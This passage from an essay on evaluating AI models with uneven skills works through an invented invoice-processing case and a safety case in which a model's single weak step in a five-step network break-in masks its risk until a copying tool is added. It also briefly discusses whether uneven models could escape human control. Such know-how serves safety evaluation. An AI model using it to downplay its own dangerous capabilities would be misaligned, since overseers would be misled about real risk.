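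7. Find out whether the weakness limits the real task. If a tool can do the weak part, the evaluator should test the model with the tool, including whether the model uses it when needed and copies the result correctly.

### An invented example

Suppose a company wants a model to process scanned invoices. In a first evaluation, the model scores 95% on competition mathematics. It adds up 99% of five-line invoices correctly, reads 97% of scans without a mistake and enters 99.5% of results correctly in the accounts. The manager sees the mathematics score and assumes that the model will also handle longer invoices well.

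The company's typical invoice has 20 lines, though, and some have 80. In the evaluator's tests, the model adds up 90% of the 20-line invoices and 40% of the 80-line ones correctly when it answers directly. Its wrong totals change from one attempt to the next, which suggests slips. Letting it run a short program raises accuracy to 99.9% at both lengths. When it reads scans, however, the model misreads the same figures every time, and neither extra reasoning nor voting helps.

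If the three parts succeed independently, the share of 20-line invoices that the system gets completely right is

$$0.97 \times 0.90 \times 0.995 \approx 87\% \quad \text{before the repair, and} \quad 0.97 \times 0.999 \times 0.995 \approx 96\% \quad \text{after it.}$$

Most of the remaining failures come from reading the scans. The table shows how an evaluator might revise four forecasts for the coming year, again with invented numbers.

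| Forecast | After the first scores | After testing longer invoices | After trying repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gets at least 95% of 20-line invoices right | 70% | 15% | 85% |
| The system gets at least 99% of them right | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| A new version adds 80 lines reliably when answering directly | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| A new version scores at least 95% on competition mathematics | 90% | 90% | 90% |

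The program restores the first forecast but hardly affects the second, which now depends on better vision. It doesn't change the third, because using a program to add doesn't make a model better at adding directly. The mathematics forecast stays the same throughout, since wrong totals on long invoices are weak evidence about performance on competition problems.

### Dangerous abilities and reliable ones

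The same weakness can lead a safety evaluator to make a more serious mistake. Suppose breaking into a computer network takes five steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps but only 2% of the time at the fifth, which is copying a long key exactly. Its overall success rate is about 1.3%, so an evaluator might report that the model poses little risk. But if someone adds a copying tool that works 95% of the time, the rate rises to 62% without any change to the model.

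A low score on a dangerous task is therefore reassuring only for the setting tested. Adding a few long examples to the training data was enough to remove an apparent barrier in multiplication, and an attacker might fix a model's weak step just as easily. A safety evaluation should therefore score each step separately, then repeat the whole task with the weak step done for the model.

Morris and colleagues point out that complex attacks rarely depend on one narrow skill, and that a very uneven model may need people to fill its gaps. They suggest that such a model is arguably less likely to escape human control. That is plausible for a model acting alone, but a person who wants to misuse the model can fill the gaps. Some weaknesses last, as difficulty counting objects in images has so far, and they may give protection in the meantime. An evaluator who relies on such a weakness should name the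 changes that would remove it and retest when any of them happens.

The opposite mistake is to treat a peak score as evidence of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development. Larger models were often less consistent from run to run, although they were generally better at estimating their own confidence and handling changed conditions. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

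Whether the best or the worst result matters more depends on the use. A model that succeeds in 5% of break-in attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, if the attempts are independent and failures have little consequence for the attacker. But if a payroll system handles 95% of payments correctly and its errors are independent, it has only an 8% chance of processing 50 payments without a mistake.
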